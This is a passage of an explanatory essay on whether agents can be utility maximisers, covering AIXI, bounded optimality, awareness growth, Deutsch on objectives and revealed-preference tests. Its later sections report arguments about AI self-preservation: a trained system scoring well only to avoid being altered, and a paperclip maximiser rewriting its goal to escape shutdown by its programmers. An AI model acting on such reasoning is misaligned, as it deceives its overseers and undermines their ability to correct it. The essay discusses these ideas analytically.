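This method is called dynamic programming. With only three rivers, it saves little work. With sixty rivers and thirty bridges over each, there would be 30^60 routes, the same as Heylighen's figure for chess, but the composer could find the quickest with about 53,000 additions.

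The method would even work on his 10^2000 answers if their utility had the right form. Suppose each pair of neighbouring words had a score and an answer's utility was the sum of these scores. A computer could then find the best answer with about 50 billion additions, which would take minutes at most. If an answer's utility was the number of times it contained the word "paperclip", the computer would not need to search, because the best answer would be that word repeated 500 times.

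Dynamic programming works for the walk because the best way onward from a bridge does not depend on how she got there. But the best way to continue an answer depends on what it already says. The last sentence may contradict the first, and a joke in the middle may depend on both. If the utility of an answer depended on all its words together, with no discernible pattern, the only way to guarantee finding the best answer would be to check them all.

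Heylighen's argument depends on his claim that the variables interact and cannot be assessed separately, and the huge numbers add little to it. The claim is convincing for a goal like removing all obstacles. But interaction is a matter of degree, and problems with a lot of it may still have some structure to exploit. In chess, for example, programs can skip lines of play that cannot affect the result and still be sure of the right move, but this does not save enough time. Russell and Subramanian say in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a chess program that works out the right move may take 10^50 times too long.

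He also conflates computing the utility of a given answer with finding the answer that has the highest utility. The first can be easy even when the second is infeasible. In chess, checking whether a position is checkmate takes a moment, but finding a forced win from the opening may be beyond any machine.

An agent with a single goal may be very good at pursuing it even where exact maximising is impossible. Chess programs cannot calculate perfect play from the opening, but they beat every human player. Heylighen's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a maximiser that calculates the best action than to his target, the maximiser with a single goal.

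He offers no experiment to support his claim about creativity, and the claim depends on how the system decides what contributes to its goal. A system that considered only things with an obvious use would have ignored the burrs that led to Velcro. One that could trace every indirect benefit would have considered them, but that calculation grows too large. His claim is therefore plausible for a machine with limited time, but weak for one with unlimited time.

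### Too costly and impossible in principle

Heylighen calls a task physically uncomputable if it needs more steps than any physical machine could take. Computer scientists usually use "uncomputable" in a stricter sense, to mean that no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Going through 10^2000 answers is computable in this sense, because the list ends. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that with infinite computing power a program could solve chess or Go by exhaustive search.

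Some problems of choice are uncomputable. No program can find the best plan in every case for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and has to plan for an unlimited future. If the agent can always see the exact state of its surroundings and knows the probability of each outcome of its actions, there are reasonably efficient methods for finding the best plan.

The most ambitious calculating maximiser yet defined also belongs on the uncomputable side. It is called AIXI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed it as a model of an agent that can learn to do well in any surroundings that a computer could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in one line:

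a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

AIXI acts in rounds. In each round it does something, then receives an observation and a reward. The symbols mean:

- k is the present round and m is the last round of its life.
- a is an action, o an observation such as a camera image, and r a reward, which is a number. The small letters show the round.
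- r_k + … + r_m is all the reward from now until the end. This total is AIXI's utility.
- q is a computer program that might be running the world. AIXI doesn't know which program is the true one.
- U is a general-purpose computer (here the letter does not stand for utility). Given the program q and AIXI's actions, it produces a series of observations and rewards.
- The final Σ adds up the weights of every program that would produce a given series of observations and rewards, including those AIXI has already received. A program that disagrees with AIXI's experience therefore drops out.
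- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so AIXI favours simple explanations.
- The other Σ signs average over what might happen in each round, and each max picks the best action for that round. They alternate because AIXI will see the result of one action before it chooses the next.
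- arg max means the action that gives the highest total.

Suppose AIXI is in its last round and only two programs fit its experience. The first is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The second is 5 bits long and gives 0 for going left and 10 for going right. Going left scores 1 × 1/8 = 0.125 and going right scores 10 × 1/32 = 0.3125, so AIXI goes right, even though it assigns the first program four times the probability of the second.

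*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal because no other agent gets a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable worlds with these weights. AIXI does not get the highest reward in every possible world. Hutter expects it to be highly creative, because creative people are often more successful and AIXI is "the ultimate success-driven agent". He admits that nobody has proved this or produced an example.

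No computer can run AIXI because of the final sum, which requires finding every program that matches AIXI's history. There are infinitely many programs to check. A computer could start running them a few steps at a time, but some would produce nothing for a long while. No general method can determine whether such a program will eventually produce the right output or run for ever, so there is no way to confirm that the sum is complete.

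A program might still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right answer, without anyone knowing when they had. Hutter thought that AIXI was computable in this weaker sense. Leike and Hutter later proved that the standard version, with an unlimited future, is not. One reason is that two actions may be equally good. AIXI could pick either, but the estimates may keep changing which one ranks higher and never settle. The estimates can settle if AIXI accepts any action within a small margin of the best and its designers also change how they define the value of the future.

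Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it is still far too slow to be practical. A rougher approximation has learned simple games, including noughts and crosses and Pac-Man, by trial and error without being told the rules.

These results concern an agent that starts out knowing nothing about what sort of world it is in. By contrast, a composer who knows that she can choose between a 2% chance of 1,000 and a certain 10 can calculate the best choice in her head, and a computer can find the best move in any position in noughts and crosses. One could also defend AIXI as an ideal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes the view that human limits are irrelevant to how agents ought to think. That view may be a good defence of AIXI as an ideal, but it does not make AIXI an agent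 that could exist.

### Deciding how long to think

A limited agent could try to include the time and effort that thinking takes in its calculations. Lipman imagines someone choosing between $100 and a sum that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She knows the rule but doesn't know how much it will pay.

Suppose she thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not. Either option then has an expected value of $100. If she finds out first, she will get $200 half the time and take the $100 otherwise, which averages $150. Finding out is therefore worthwhile if she values the time and effort it takes at less than $50. But she may not know how long it will take. She could look for a book on testing for primes, but that would also take time, so she would need to decide whether to look for it, and that decision raises the same problem.

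An agent that calculated every choice, including whether to calculate, would never act. To act, an agent has to start or stop thinking at some point without having worked out whether it should. This rules out the purest kind of calculating maximiser, even for small problems. The agent may still choose well, since it may happen to stop at the best point.

The economist Herbert Simon suggested that people and firms stop when they find something good enough, which he called satisficing. As Russell and Subramanian describe it, a satisficer sets a standard in advance and deliberates until it finds a solution that meets it. With the right standard, a satisficer can do as well as any maximiser. Suppose the composer is trying out random settings on her synthesiser. Each is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and the effort of trying one subtracts 2 from her gain. No rule does better on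 average than stopping at the first setting worth at least 80. She then tries five settings on average and ends up with one worth 90 on average, for a gain of 80 after subtracting 10 for effort. With a standard of 50 she would gain only 71 on average, and with a standard of 95 only 57.5, because she would search for too long.

She need not have calculated that figure, because a standard she picked up by habit would give her the same result. To calculate it, she would have had to know how the values were spread and decide that the calculation was worth doing, so the regress would return.

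Lipman instead starts with the actions an agent could take and adds every procedure for choosing between them, such as testing the number and then acting on the result. The agent may be unsure how well these procedures would work, so Lipman adds procedures for choosing between them, and so on. He asks whether this regress ever reaches a set of options that already includes every way the agent could reduce her uncertainty about those options.

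Going through the first level, the second, the third and so on without end is generally not enough, because a procedure that does one computation from each level in turn appears only after all of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence with transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count beyond the ordinary ones. He proves that the set eventually stops growing if there is a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. The agent then picks whatever option seems best to her.

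Lipman's result answers a question economists had about whether they could consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the best way to decide. The economist, not the agent, goes through the infinite sequence. The proof shows that the final set of options exists without showing how to construct it, and what seems best to the agent may be far from best. Lipman also assumes that people choose what seems best to them. His result therefore supports calling such an agent an as-if maximiser, relative to how things look to her, but it does not give her a calculation she could carry out.

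A good way of deciding can also produce a bad decision. Simon distinguished choosing the appropriate action from using an effective procedure for choosing, given the limits of human thought (quoted in Thorstad, 2022, *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*). Suppose the composer always takes the commission that pays more, because comparing commissions thoroughly would take more effort than the better choices would be worth. One day, following the rule leads her to take a tedious job that she values less than the one she turned down. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) discusses this kind of case together with the regress. Some philosophers respond by relaxing the standards for a rational choice, and others by saying that a choice is rational if the thinking behind it was. Thorstad prefers to assess the choice and the thinking separately, which means the composer can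 be right to use her rule and wrong to take the job.

### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian apply a similar idea to machines. They think that AI researchers should stop asking for the best action at each moment, since no machine can always find it in time, and ask for the best program. An agent has bounded optimality if its program does at least as well as any other program that its machine could run:

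l_opt = arg max_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments it might face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. V already accounts for thinking time. For example, a chess program that is still searching for a perfect move when its clock runs out loses the game, which lowers its score.

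Their example is chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. Such a memory holds 2^26 bits, about 67 million, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with some 20 million digits and far larger than 10^2000. But the number is finite, so at least one program does at least as well as all the others. Unlike perfect chess, the best program's level of play is achievable by definition, because the program is one of those the machine can run.

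Russell and Subramanian have not found that program, but for simpler tasks they can prove which program is best. One example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must send each letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. It has several rules for choosing a bin, and slower rules tend to be more accurate. Suppose one rule takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 on average, another takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program uses the 5-second rule. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time up to 10 seconds, the 7-second rule finishes in time only 30% of the time and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second rule finishes in time half the time and scores 0.25, so it is the better choice even though it is less accurate.

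The machine avoids the regress because the designers have already done this arithmetic. The designers still have to decide how long to look for a good program, but a machine could also get the best program through luck or long trial and error. But the program is best only for a particular machine and range of environments. The 5-second rule would be useless if the letters started to arrive every 3 seconds.

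Such a program need not calculate which action maximises utility. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as something outside the agent that defines the designer's problem, and they say the agent may or may not contain a representation of it. The best chess program for a small computer would probably calculate a good deal, because looking ahead helps it win, while the letter sorter might only follow a fixed rule.

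The program that scores best on a utility function, among those a machine can run, need not maximise that function in each choice. The best chess program for a small machine will sometimes play a worse move than another legal one, because any program the machine could run that found the better move would do worse elsewhere. It might even end up back where it started, like the professor who paid to get her own job back, if the memory needed to prevent this was more useful for something else. Its behaviour would still fit some utility function over complete histories, but so would the behaviour of any agent with a fixed policy.

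The best program is also not clearly a single-goal maximiser. A single utility function ranks it above the others, but that function need not govern every process inside it. The program could be a patchwork of rules and motives, including some that do not aim at the goal they serve. Animals, as Heylighen describes them, may be like this. Pain, taste and fear do not add up to a single number in the animal, yet he thinks that natural selection shaped them all to promote survival and reproduction. An animal that calculated its chances of survival before every bite might well do worse. Natural selection does not guarantee the best possible design, since an animal only has to do better than its rivals.

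## Options and goals that are not given in advance

The designers of Russell and Subramanian's letter sorter decided beforehand that sorting letters was worthwhile, so the machine never has to work that out. Any agent that maximises expected utility likewise needs its options, outcomes and utilities before it can start calculating. People often have to come up with these as they go along, and they revise them later. This is a problem for the calculating maximiser, which cannot include anything it has not thought of. It is a worse problem for the single-goal maximiser, because its one utility function has to cover everything it will ever choose between.

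### Small worlds

Savage set out his version of expected utility theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but he knew that nobody could apply it to everything at once. Someone who took "look before you leap" to its limit would have to choose a single plan for the rest of her life, with instructions for every possible state of the world. Savage called this ridiculous and added that people cannot even plan a picnic that way. They reason instead about what he called a small world, a simplified picture that ignores most of the differences between possible futures.

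The composer's free afternoon is a small world. She has two options, and tinkering with the synthesiser yields either something worth 1,000 or nothing. In a more detailed description, "something worth 1,000" is itself a gamble, because a wonderful sound is of little use to her if she never finds a piece to put it in. The simple description is adequate if working through the details would have led her to the same figure. Savage thought small worlds would rarely mislead people badly, but he admitted he had no practical test for spotting the ones that do.

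Even a very powerful agent would have to simplify its model of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to describing good reasoning by agents that are part of their surroundings, points out that the model has to fit inside the world it represents.

A small world omits some things the composer could readily consider, such as her chances of finding a use for the sound. Other things are missing because they have never occurred to her. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this limited awareness. By their definition, someone is aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Early industrialists who had no idea that burning coal could warm the planet were unaware in this sense, and so is someone who momentarily forgets that her health might affect her choice of career.

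Awareness growth is coming to conceive of something new, and it can take two forms. Suppose you are deciding whether to buy a flat or keep renting, and you have considered only whether the rent will rise. If you then realise that the landlord might sell, you add a possibility that none of the old ones covered, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion. If you next realise that interest rates might go up, each possibility splits into one where they do and one where they don't, which is refinement.

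People can also fail to think of options. In Steele and Stefánsson's simplified version of an episode from Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can keep digging it up by hand or release a moth that might eat it. She does not consider that the moth might also eat native plants, or think of using a chemical that targets the cactus. The real moth controlled the cactus, but some other species that people brought to Australia to control pests had worse results.

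### Pricing music nobody has thought of

Suppose the composer has never conceived of making music by cutting up recordings of street noise. Her options for next year are still an opera, a string quartet and jingles, to which she assigns utilities of 100, 70 and 0. The 70 came from asking how large a chance of the opera would make her give up a guaranteed quartet. Nobody can ask her the same question about street-noise music without telling her what it is, and that would expand her awareness. She has no preferences about this music yet, so she has no utility for it, not even an unnoticed one.

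One repair is to add a catch-all outcome to her list, such as "something I haven't thought of". If tinkering has a 2% chance of leading to it and the commission is still worth 10, she should tinker as long as the catch-all is worth more than 500. She might estimate its worth by averaging the worth of her past surprises.

This is a sensible way to decide whether to explore, but it does not help her choose what to make, because the figure is an average over things she cannot tell apart. She can't use it to rank street-noise music against some other music she has not conceived of, or to plan a route to either. When she finds something new, she will need to give it its own utility, which may be far from the average.

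Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic doubt, which is whether an agent with limited awareness can understand "every possibility other than the ones I can name". She would apparently have to grasp the full set of possibilities and take away the ones she can name, but if she could grasp the full set, her awareness would not be limited. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people reason perfectly well with vague ideas, and that wise people often do so. They object only to a catch-all that is supposed to cover every other way the world might be.

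A defender could say that the catch-all is part of the theorist's description of the composer, who need not have it in mind herself. The theorist would treat her as giving it a probability of zero. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this describes how she looks to someone who knows more than she does, whereas they want principles she could follow given what she knows. They use a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever an agent suspects she may have left out. It suits people who expect surprises, such as those considering whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, since nobody can yet fully predict the effects. An agent who doesn't suspect that she is missing anything doesn't have even this modest catch-all.

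A utility maximiser that expects surprises can still prepare for them by keeping money in reserve or avoiding choices it cannot undo. But it has to lump together all the possibilities it has not thought of.

### Updating on a new idea

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for what to do once the surprise has come. They call it reverse Bayesianism. (Ordinary Bayesian reasoning revises probabilities when someone learns that a possibility she had already considered is true.) Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, write it like this:

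P(A) / P(B) = P₊(A) / P₊(B)

A and B are two simple possibilities that the agent already had in mind and that cannot both be true. P and P₊ are her probabilities before and after her awareness grows, and neither A nor B had a probability of zero. Under the rule, new ideas should not change the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones.

Suppose the composer thinks that either a quartet or a song cycle will win a competition, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. She then learns that street-noise music exists and decides that it has a 1/4 chance of winning. Under the rule, she divides the remaining 3/4 in the old ratio of two to one, so the quartet gets 1/2 and the song cycle 1/4. The rule doesn't determine the probability of the new option, so she still has to do most of the reasoning about it herself.

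Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality either, because a new idea can be evidence about the old ones. In their example, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests something you had not thought of, that they were planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely compared with friendship, so the ratio changes.

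Refinement can have the same effect. In another of their examples, you don't know whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and you then realise that the film's French or German might be easy or hard to follow. You take the owner to be simple-minded, so you expect easy language. Say you first thought the two genres equally likely, and you now put the chance of easy language at 80%. Say you also think that 70% of films in easy language are thrillers, and 30% of films in hard language are. The probability of a thriller then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

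One could save the rule by splitting the episode into two steps. First the new idea arrives and changes no ratios, and then separate learning changes them. Steele and Stefánsson think this is contrived, since nothing prompts the second step. They allow that the rule may hold in the restricted setting Karni and Vierø had in mind, where new possibilities exclude the old ones.

Even a perfect rule of this kind would only give probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's goals as given and leave it to others to analyse them.

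### Learning what matters

The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people learn from experience what matters, much as they learn what is true. He opposes the view that people can reason only about how to get what they already want. He thinks an agent who reasoned only in this way would do badly in unfamiliar surroundings, because she would be stuck with desires she had formed elsewhere.

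Suppose the composer takes a teaching job for the money. Several lessons absorb her completely, and she concludes that teaching is worth doing. She didn't work this out from her earlier goals. Someone who believes in single-goal maximisers could say that she wanted enjoyment all along and has discovered a new source of it. Millgram answers that enjoyment is a sign that something is worthwhile, much as a sensation is a sign of what is going on around her, and that enjoyment is not her goal. The two accounts have different implications if she is offered a pill that would make her enjoy sorting gravel just as much. If enjoyment is her goal, sorting gravel with the pill is as good as teaching. Many people would say that it isn't, which favours Millgram, although a defender of the single-goal view could then propose some subtler lifelong goal.

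Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to acquire a value. One of her examples is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about it, or she would not need the class. If she only wanted a good grade, she would have no reason to keep listening once she got the grade. Callard says such a person acts on a value she grasps only in part, and knows that her present reasons fall short of the ones she hopes to have.

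The student thinks her present sense of music's value is flawed and expects the class to correct it. A maximiser can imitate her by assigning a high utility to becoming a music lover. A maximiser with a single goal could also correct its beliefs about music, such as how much pleasure it would bring, but it could not regard its own standard of value as needing correction.

### Choosing for a different self

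In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences pose a problem for decision theory because they teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. Before someone becomes a parent, Paul argues, she cannot know what it will be like for her, so she can't give the outcome a utility based on that. And if parenthood will change her preferences, it is unclear whether she should go by her current preferences or her later ones. Paul suggests that people might choose or decline such experiences based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

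Richard Pettigrew defends maximising in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats not knowing what parenthood will be like as ordinary uncertainty. The composer can assign a probability to each value she might come to place on it, perhaps by asking parents who resemble her. To deal with changing preferences, he has her take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves.

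If we leave out her past self for simplicity, her present self might give 10 to a life without children and 4 to life as a parent. Her future self will give 12 to being a parent if she has a child, and 9 to being childless if she doesn't. With equal weights, having a child scores (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 and not having one scores (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5, so she should remain childless. If her present self gets only a quarter of the weight, having a child scores higher, by 10 to 9.25. The answer changes when her present self's weight passes one third.

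The result therefore depends on the weights, and the theory leaves people a lot of freedom in choosing them. It also needs a common scale, so that a 12 from the parent means the same as a 12 from the woman she is today. If Pettigrew can supply both the weights and the scale, he shows that an agent whose goals change can still be a calculating maximiser, though not that she has had one goal throughout. Awareness growth also limits what she can put into the sum. She can give a probability to coming to love parenthood because she knows what a parent is, but only the catch-all covers coming to love something she has never conceived of.

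### Deutsch on creating objectives

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim, that an agent capable of original thought cannot have a fixed objective. His essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) starts from imitation. If someone cuts a groove in a piece of wood and packs it with kindling, a learner who wants to copy her usefully has to guess that she is trying to light a fire, and how each action helps. Updating probabilities cannot produce that guess, he argues, because it can only adjust or choose between guesses the learner already has. The learner has to invent explanations and then criticise them, and Deutsch follows Karl Popper in thinking that all new knowledge arises this way.

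He thinks people acquire objectives in the same way. The search for understanding covers a space of ideas that, like the space of chess games, is too large to go through, but no one has set its goal beforehand. He writes that "objectives are ideas like any others", and people create and improve them as part of the search.

Deutsch contrasts chess programs with an artificial general intelligence, by which he means a machine that thinks as people do. A chess program's goal is always checkmate or, failing that, a draw. He says that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the program's search more tightly to moves likely to achieve that goal. An artificial general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one. It could try to win with an amusing arrangement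 of pieces, as grandmasters occasionally do, or invent another game. A chess program cannot generate these ideas because its designers have excluded them, and Deutsch says that excluding them is what enables it to play chess.

He concludes that developers cannot build such a machine by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. If rewards and punishments from outside dominated its decisions, they would be "poison" to it, as they are to creative thought in people. He compares building an intelligence that could not help playing chess to raising a child who is unable to choose her own path in life.

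Deutsch argues from history. Early humans could already think creatively, since otherwise they could not have learned a language, yet they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that used reward and punishment to make everyone conform. He infers that forcing a mind's creativity into a single channel makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen problems, so he does not expect a creative machine to turn the world into paperclips. This is a bold reading of very thin evidence. Small populations might also explain the stagnation. Deutsch dismisses population size as the main factor by pointing to ancient Athens, but one inventive city cannot show why prehistoric people invented so little.

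Several of his claims describe the AI of 2019. He says that no AI could then imitate unfamiliar complex behaviour, that all progress in AI had come from narrowing what programs could consider, and that no program had any idea what it was doing or why. The claim about narrowing fits later progress poorly, because language models improved largely through training on more text about more subjects. The agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island also made up a hopping game, which is the sort of thing he said a mere AI could not do. He could reply that the agents' starting instructions to be curious had pushed them towards it.

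Deutsch's view of thinking does not depend on those claims, and he has since repeated it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that passing this test would convince him.

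The abandoned chess game does not rule out a single-goal maximiser. A player who has always preferred interesting positions to wins will give up a win for one every time, without any change in her utility function. Designers could also build in a reward for novelty or curiosity, but that would be one more objective fixed in advance. Deutsch's argument also requires that the player can form a new idea of what is interesting during the game and come to care about it. A critic can reply that some deeper goal, such as understanding, stays the same throughout. But if people also keep revising their idea of what counts as understanding, as Deutsch thinks they do, they can't use that goal to rank options until they decide what it means, and their decision changes as they learn.

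### Fixed goals wrapped around everything else

Writers on AI safety often take the opposite view for granted. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist says they tend to assume that an advanced AI has one final goal, and that an outermost process, which the post calls a wrapper, chooses which of the system's abilities to use, and when, to serve that goal. They also assume that nothing that happens inside the system, including what it learns while using its abilities, can change the goal. Such a system is a single-goal maximiser with a particular internal structure.

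The post argues that a system's capabilities don't come from the wrapper. A system that wants paperclips and is good at chess wins because of its chess routine, not because it wants paperclips. The same goes for planning, proving theorems and working out what other people are thinking. These abilities can serve many goals, and humans used them to outstrip the other apes without having a wrapper. People's goals change over a lifetime, and they often welcome the change. nostalgebraist asks why an advanced AI could not be like that.

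The sequel, nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), argues that human values have to be open to revision because they are about the same world as human beliefs. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a branch of physics, at thirty, without needing to understand either subject at eight. A parent may say she loves her child unconditionally, then hear about a machine that could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's and realise that her love had a condition she had never had reason to consider. A mind with a wrapper might come to see that its goal was as confused as an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, but it would still pursue that goal.

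nostalgebraist calls the sequel more poetic than argumentative, and the examples do leave room for a reply. The physicist of thirty may have wanted the same thing all along, such as to understand how remarkable things work, and spaceships may have been her first guess at where to find it. Vladimir Nesov made a similar point in a comment on the post. On what he calls the standard position, human values look changeable only because the goal behind them is complicated.

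Nesov also argued that even if advanced AIs start without fixed goals, they are likely to acquire them or to build other systems that have them. Unstable goals are wasteful. If the composer cared only about opera in odd months and only about film music in even ones, she might spend her savings on a stage set in January, sell it at a loss in February to buy recording equipment, and sell that in March. In any month she could see that one settled goal would serve her better, though which goal she preferred would depend on the month. She might compromise by permanently giving both kinds of music equal weight. A capable system that could alter itself might do the same.

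This is a good argument about an agent that can foresee that pursuing one of its goals will undo what it did for another. It is weaker when the agent wants to change. Callard's student doesn't regard her future love of music as a rival that will waste her resources, so she has no reason to protect herself from it. An agent could refuse all changes of goal as a precaution, but if Millgram is right, it would then do worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Another commenter, TurnTrout, objected that nobody had ever observed a trained system with a single goal that was active in every situation.

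*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* offers a different reason to expect fixed goals, based on how developers train AI. Training repeatedly adjusts a system to score better on some measure. A system that faces only one simple kind of task can do well with habits suited to that task, just as a pocket calculator works without goals. But if training covers a huge variety of settings, many of them new to the system, the post argues that any habit, or any goal that merely resembles the measure, will fail in at least one of them. Training will then correct it. According to the post, the only approach that works in every setting is to represent the measure itself and pursue it.

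The next step in the argument is that the system will pursue nothing else. Some of the settings will offer few resources and little chance of a good score. Any other interest will sometimes use up resources the system needs, so training will gradually remove it. If this is right, training would also remove play, unless play raised the score later.

The post does not claim that training will produce perfect wrappers, and it allows that the process may stop halfway, as it did with humans. A more serious objection, raised in a reply, is that a system that wanted something else entirely could do just as well in training if it understood that a good score would protect it from being altered. Training therefore cannot reliably select a system that really wants a high score over this one. The critic adds that the argument risks being circular, because whenever training fails to produce the predicted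 kind of system, its defender can say that the settings were not varied enough. The author then argues instead that varied training would at least produce a part of the system that invents new habits for new settings and has authority over the rest. The critic sees no reason why the system could not call on that part when it needed to and otherwise carry on as before. People do something like this when they stop to think in a strange situation.

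Neither side had an experiment that could settle the matter. Humans are generally intelligent without a wrapper, so intelligence does not require one. Whether training still tends to produce wrappers probably depends on what it rewards and how long it lasts.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent that begins with a single fixed goal might choose to give it up, though normally it would refuse. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to thumbtacks would keep its current goal because that would lead to more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe circumstances in which the same test would lead an agent to change its goal.

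They imagine that the programmers of a paperclip maximiser become afraid of it and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise as soon as it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Suppose it would make 1,000 paperclips if left alone, but there is a 90% chance that the programmers will switch it off unless it changes. Without the change, its expected total is 100 paperclips. If changing makes it safe but reduces its output to 500, the change is still better by its original standard, because it can expect to make five times as many paperclips.

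Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can have reason to change its utility function rather than just act as if it had, because others sometimes reward the change itself. In their example, a villain has a scanner that reads utility functions and will shoot the agent unless it adopts a new one. They conclude that an agent will usually rewrite its goal only if it expects to do better by the old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function. A machine more powerful than everyone around it would not have this reason to change.

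An agent's changes to its own goals can be strange. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, hoping the enemies will make a great many to spite it. An agent negotiating with another over how to split $100 could make itself unable to bear getting less than $80. The other would probably give in, but if both did this, they would get nothing.

A series of changes can also leave an agent working against its original goal, even if each change makes sense when the agent makes it. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a stronger machine that wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because they calculate that the extra thumbtacks made possible by peace would outweigh the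 loss of all paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the world of paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a condition that ruled out any later change that was bad for paperclips.

These agents are calculating maximisers at every step, and they stop being single-goal maximisers because each change of goal scores best by the goal they already have. Callard's student, by contrast, changes because she thinks her present values are inadequate. The agents never learn that anything they wanted was not worth having. Miller and colleagues briefly mention a case that does not fit this pattern, in which an AI that aims to get as many souls as possible into heaven discovers that heaven does not exist. Every plan now scores zero, so its utility function gives it no reason to prefer one new goal to another, or to look for a new goal at all.

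## Whether people and language models choose consistently

Whether an agent is an as-if maximiser depends on how consistent its choices are, which experimenters can test. They usually set prices and a budget, record what the subject buys, then change the prices and repeat.

### Testing choices against prices

Suppose the composer has $100 a month to spend on studio hours and concert tickets.

| Month | Price of an hour | Price of a ticket | What she buys | What the other month's basket would have cost |
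|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $10 | $20 | 5 tickets | $80 |
| February | $20 | $10 | 4 hours and 2 tickets | $50 |

In January she could have bought February's basket and had $20 left for another ticket. She bought five tickets instead, so if she likes having more of both goods, she must prefer the five tickets to February's basket. In February she could have bought the five tickets with half her money, but she chose the basket. No utility function that rises with the number of hours and tickets fits both choices.

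The general rule she has broken is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains it, one basket is revealed preferred to another if the subject bought it when she could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such choices links the two. GARP then requires that

if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s

Here x_t and x_s are the baskets she bought on occasions t and s, and p_s · x_t is the cost of x_t at the prices on occasion s. This means she never buys the less preferred basket when the preferred one would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function that rises with every good and that each purchase maximises within its budget. Usually many different utility functions fit the same choices.

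This test avoids the triviality problem because it fixes the outcomes in advance. They are baskets of goods, and bigger baskets are better, so nobody can make the composer's choices count as consistent by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever she did. But the experimenter may have described the outcomes badly. If a friend of hers was performing in January, a January ticket was worth more to her than a February one, and she will fail the test even though her choices were consistent.

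GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also proposed an index of how serious a failure is. It counts a comparison only if the basket she turned down would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e that leave no contradiction. January's comparison counts when e is at least 0.8, because the rejected basket cost $80 out of $100, and February's counts when e is at least 0.5. The contradiction needs both comparisons, so it disappears once e drops below 0.8, and her index is 0.8. Someone perfectly consistent scores 1.

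According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), this has become the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality. One flaw, Andrews notes, is that it can equal 1 for choices that break GARP if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Some economists prefer to measure how much money a trader could extract from the subject's inconsistencies, as in a money pump.

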